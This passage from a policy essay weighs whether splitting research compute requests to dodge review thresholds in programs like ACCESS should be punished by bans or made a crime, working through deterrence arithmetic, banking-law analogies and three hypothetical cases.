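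Deterring PIs may not require anything as severe as prison. If *p* is the chance that staff catch a split and *F* is the length of the ban in months, a PI who splits a request loses *pF* months of access on average. If splitting saves her an eight-month wait for a Maximize award, the ban deters her only if *pF* is more than eight. Staff would have to catch one split in three with a two-year ban, or about one in eight with a five-year ban. If she is only avoiding a week's work on an Accelerate proposal, a two-year ban deters her even if staff catch just one split in a hundred.

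The calculation ignores the work of writing extra requests and treats a month of lost access as no worse than a month of waiting. It still suggests that ACCESS could substantially reduce splitting by accepting Maximize requests more than twice a year. Prosecution would raise *F* greatly but might leave *p* close to zero, because prosecutors with limited time are unlikely to pursue university laboratories for requesting too much compute. This seems to have happened with structuring, where convictions are rare compared with the number of suspicious activity reports.

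A second argument for a new offense is that it could reach helpers and proxies. The structuring offense covers a friend who knowingly carries one of the deposits, but ACCESS has little power over a broker who recruits PIs and never opens an account himself. Under existing law, the broker could be charged if he and the PIs agreed to lie, because conspiracy to make a false statement is a separate federal crime with the same five-year maximum. But they may not need to lie if the forms never ask about related requests. The mandatory question would close most of that gap without a new offense.

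The most serious argument for making splitting a crime is that someone might split requests to build a dangerous model, and losing an ACCESS account would be a trivial punishment for that. This seems unlikely for the largest models, since reaching the EU's threshold would take about 140 of EuroHPC JU's smaller allocations. Smaller models for biology could be more worrying, but a crime of splitting would target the wrong thing, because a person who trained a dangerous model with one large request would be just as great a threat.

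The argument for punishing splitting is stronger for commercial clouds, where customers can buy far more compute and nobody reviews their scientific plans first. Egan and Heim want rules for those clouds to catch high-risk frontier development while imposing as little as possible on everyone else. Prevention matters more than punishment there too. Heim and Egan point out that a cloud company can restrict or shut off access at any stage, which a chipmaker can't do after it has sold a chip. Making splitting an offense might help when the customer has already finished training, since shutting off access would then be too late to prevent it.

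### What a new crime would cost

Many researchers have ordinary reasons to hold several projects, such as separate grants or teaching. A law against splitting requests could protect them by requiring proof that they intended to evade the rules, as the banking law does. But investigators often have to infer intent from a pattern of transactions, and a long investigation can harm even a researcher who is eventually cleared. The IRS seized lawful money when its agents acted on such patterns before asking about the reasons for them.

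A deeper problem is that related requests are hard to define. Anyone can tell whether two deposits add up to more than $10,000, but two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether four climate simulations are one study. It would be unfair to send someone to prison over that question. Congress could limit the offense to requests to train the same model, which are easier to recognize, but the offense would then not cover people who split other kinds of work. A program that only merges requests can use a vaguer test, because applicants can argue with staff and at worst have to write a longer proposal.

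A criminal rule would also be hardest on people with the least help. A large university has lawyers and a research office that can check a form, but a doctoral student leading her first Explore project may have neither and might decide not to apply. Exempting groups whose combined requests stay below the panel threshold would protect most students working alone, but not Osei's four students, whose ceilings add up to slightly more than that threshold. They would need to be confident that their theses count as separate.

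Finally, a program can refuse a request in advance, whereas a bank files a report and takes the deposit. The Federal Trade Commission also prefers to act early when it can. In November 2025, it warned the drugmaker Novo Nordisk that its plan to pay $6 billion up front for Metsera and file later looked like the Toshiba deal. Pfizer, which had already obtained clearance, bought Metsera instead.

If staff don't notice a split until the work is finished, advance review has failed and the used GPU-hours can't be recovered. That is a good reason to have some penalty beyond merging the requests. It doesn't justify a new crime, because a ban is already a heavy penalty for a researcher and prosecutors can already charge people who lie to get compute time.

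### Three cases

The PI with three merit-reviewed grants runs three separate studies, each with its own Discover project, and lists all three on every form. Staff may ask whether the projects share a model, but they need do nothing more once she explains that they don't. The merger rule would also keep the projects separate, because they are in substance three modest projects. If she had forgotten to list a project that turned out to be related to another, staff should merge the two and let her correct the form. ACCESS would have no reason to suspend her unless she kept forgetting to list related projects.

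Dr. Hale needs 2.8 million credits to train one model. A request that large requires an Accelerate proposal and a panel review, which she wants to avoid. She requests 1.4 million credits under her own grant and persuades a colleague, Dr. Reyes, to request the other 1.4 million under his. Each receives half of that at the start, so the pair already have 1.4 million credits by the time staff notice the matching descriptions.

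If the form never asked about related requests and the two PIs described their work accurately, staff should hold back the second halves of their credits and require an Accelerate proposal for the whole project. If both answered "no" to a direct question, they deserve a heavier penalty. ACCESS could refuse the remaining credits and turn down new requests from both for six months, or longer if they had done it before. Reyes should not get a lighter penalty for doing a friend a favor, since ACCESS doesn't give allocations to PIs with no substantive role in the project. Charging them both with making false statements, which prosecutors could in theory do, would be badly out of proportion for two academics who wanted to avoid writing a short proposal for a project the panel might well have approved.

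The last case is much more serious. An engineer works for a company on the Entity List, a US government list of organizations subject to special export restrictions. ACCESS bars anyone associated with a listed organization. He pays three PIs to open projects in their own names and lend him their passwords, then splits his training run across the three projects. Even one of these projects would break several rules, because users may not share accounts and PIs are responsible for keeping barred people out.

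Staff should suspend all three projects immediately and preserve the logs. Ten working days' notice suits a dispute over merging, but here it would give the engineer time to copy his model and delete the evidence. ACCESS says it will report unlawful activities to the authorities, who could consider false-statement charges against any PI who lied about who would use the project. The authorities might also look at export violations, depending on what the engineer was doing and for whom.

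Making it a crime to split requests would add very little in this case. The engineer would have been just as dangerous if he had used a single PI's allocation, and he split the run mainly to make himself harder to find. The three PIs may not be equally to blame. If he stole one of the passwords, that PI should get her allocation back as soon as staff have secured her account.
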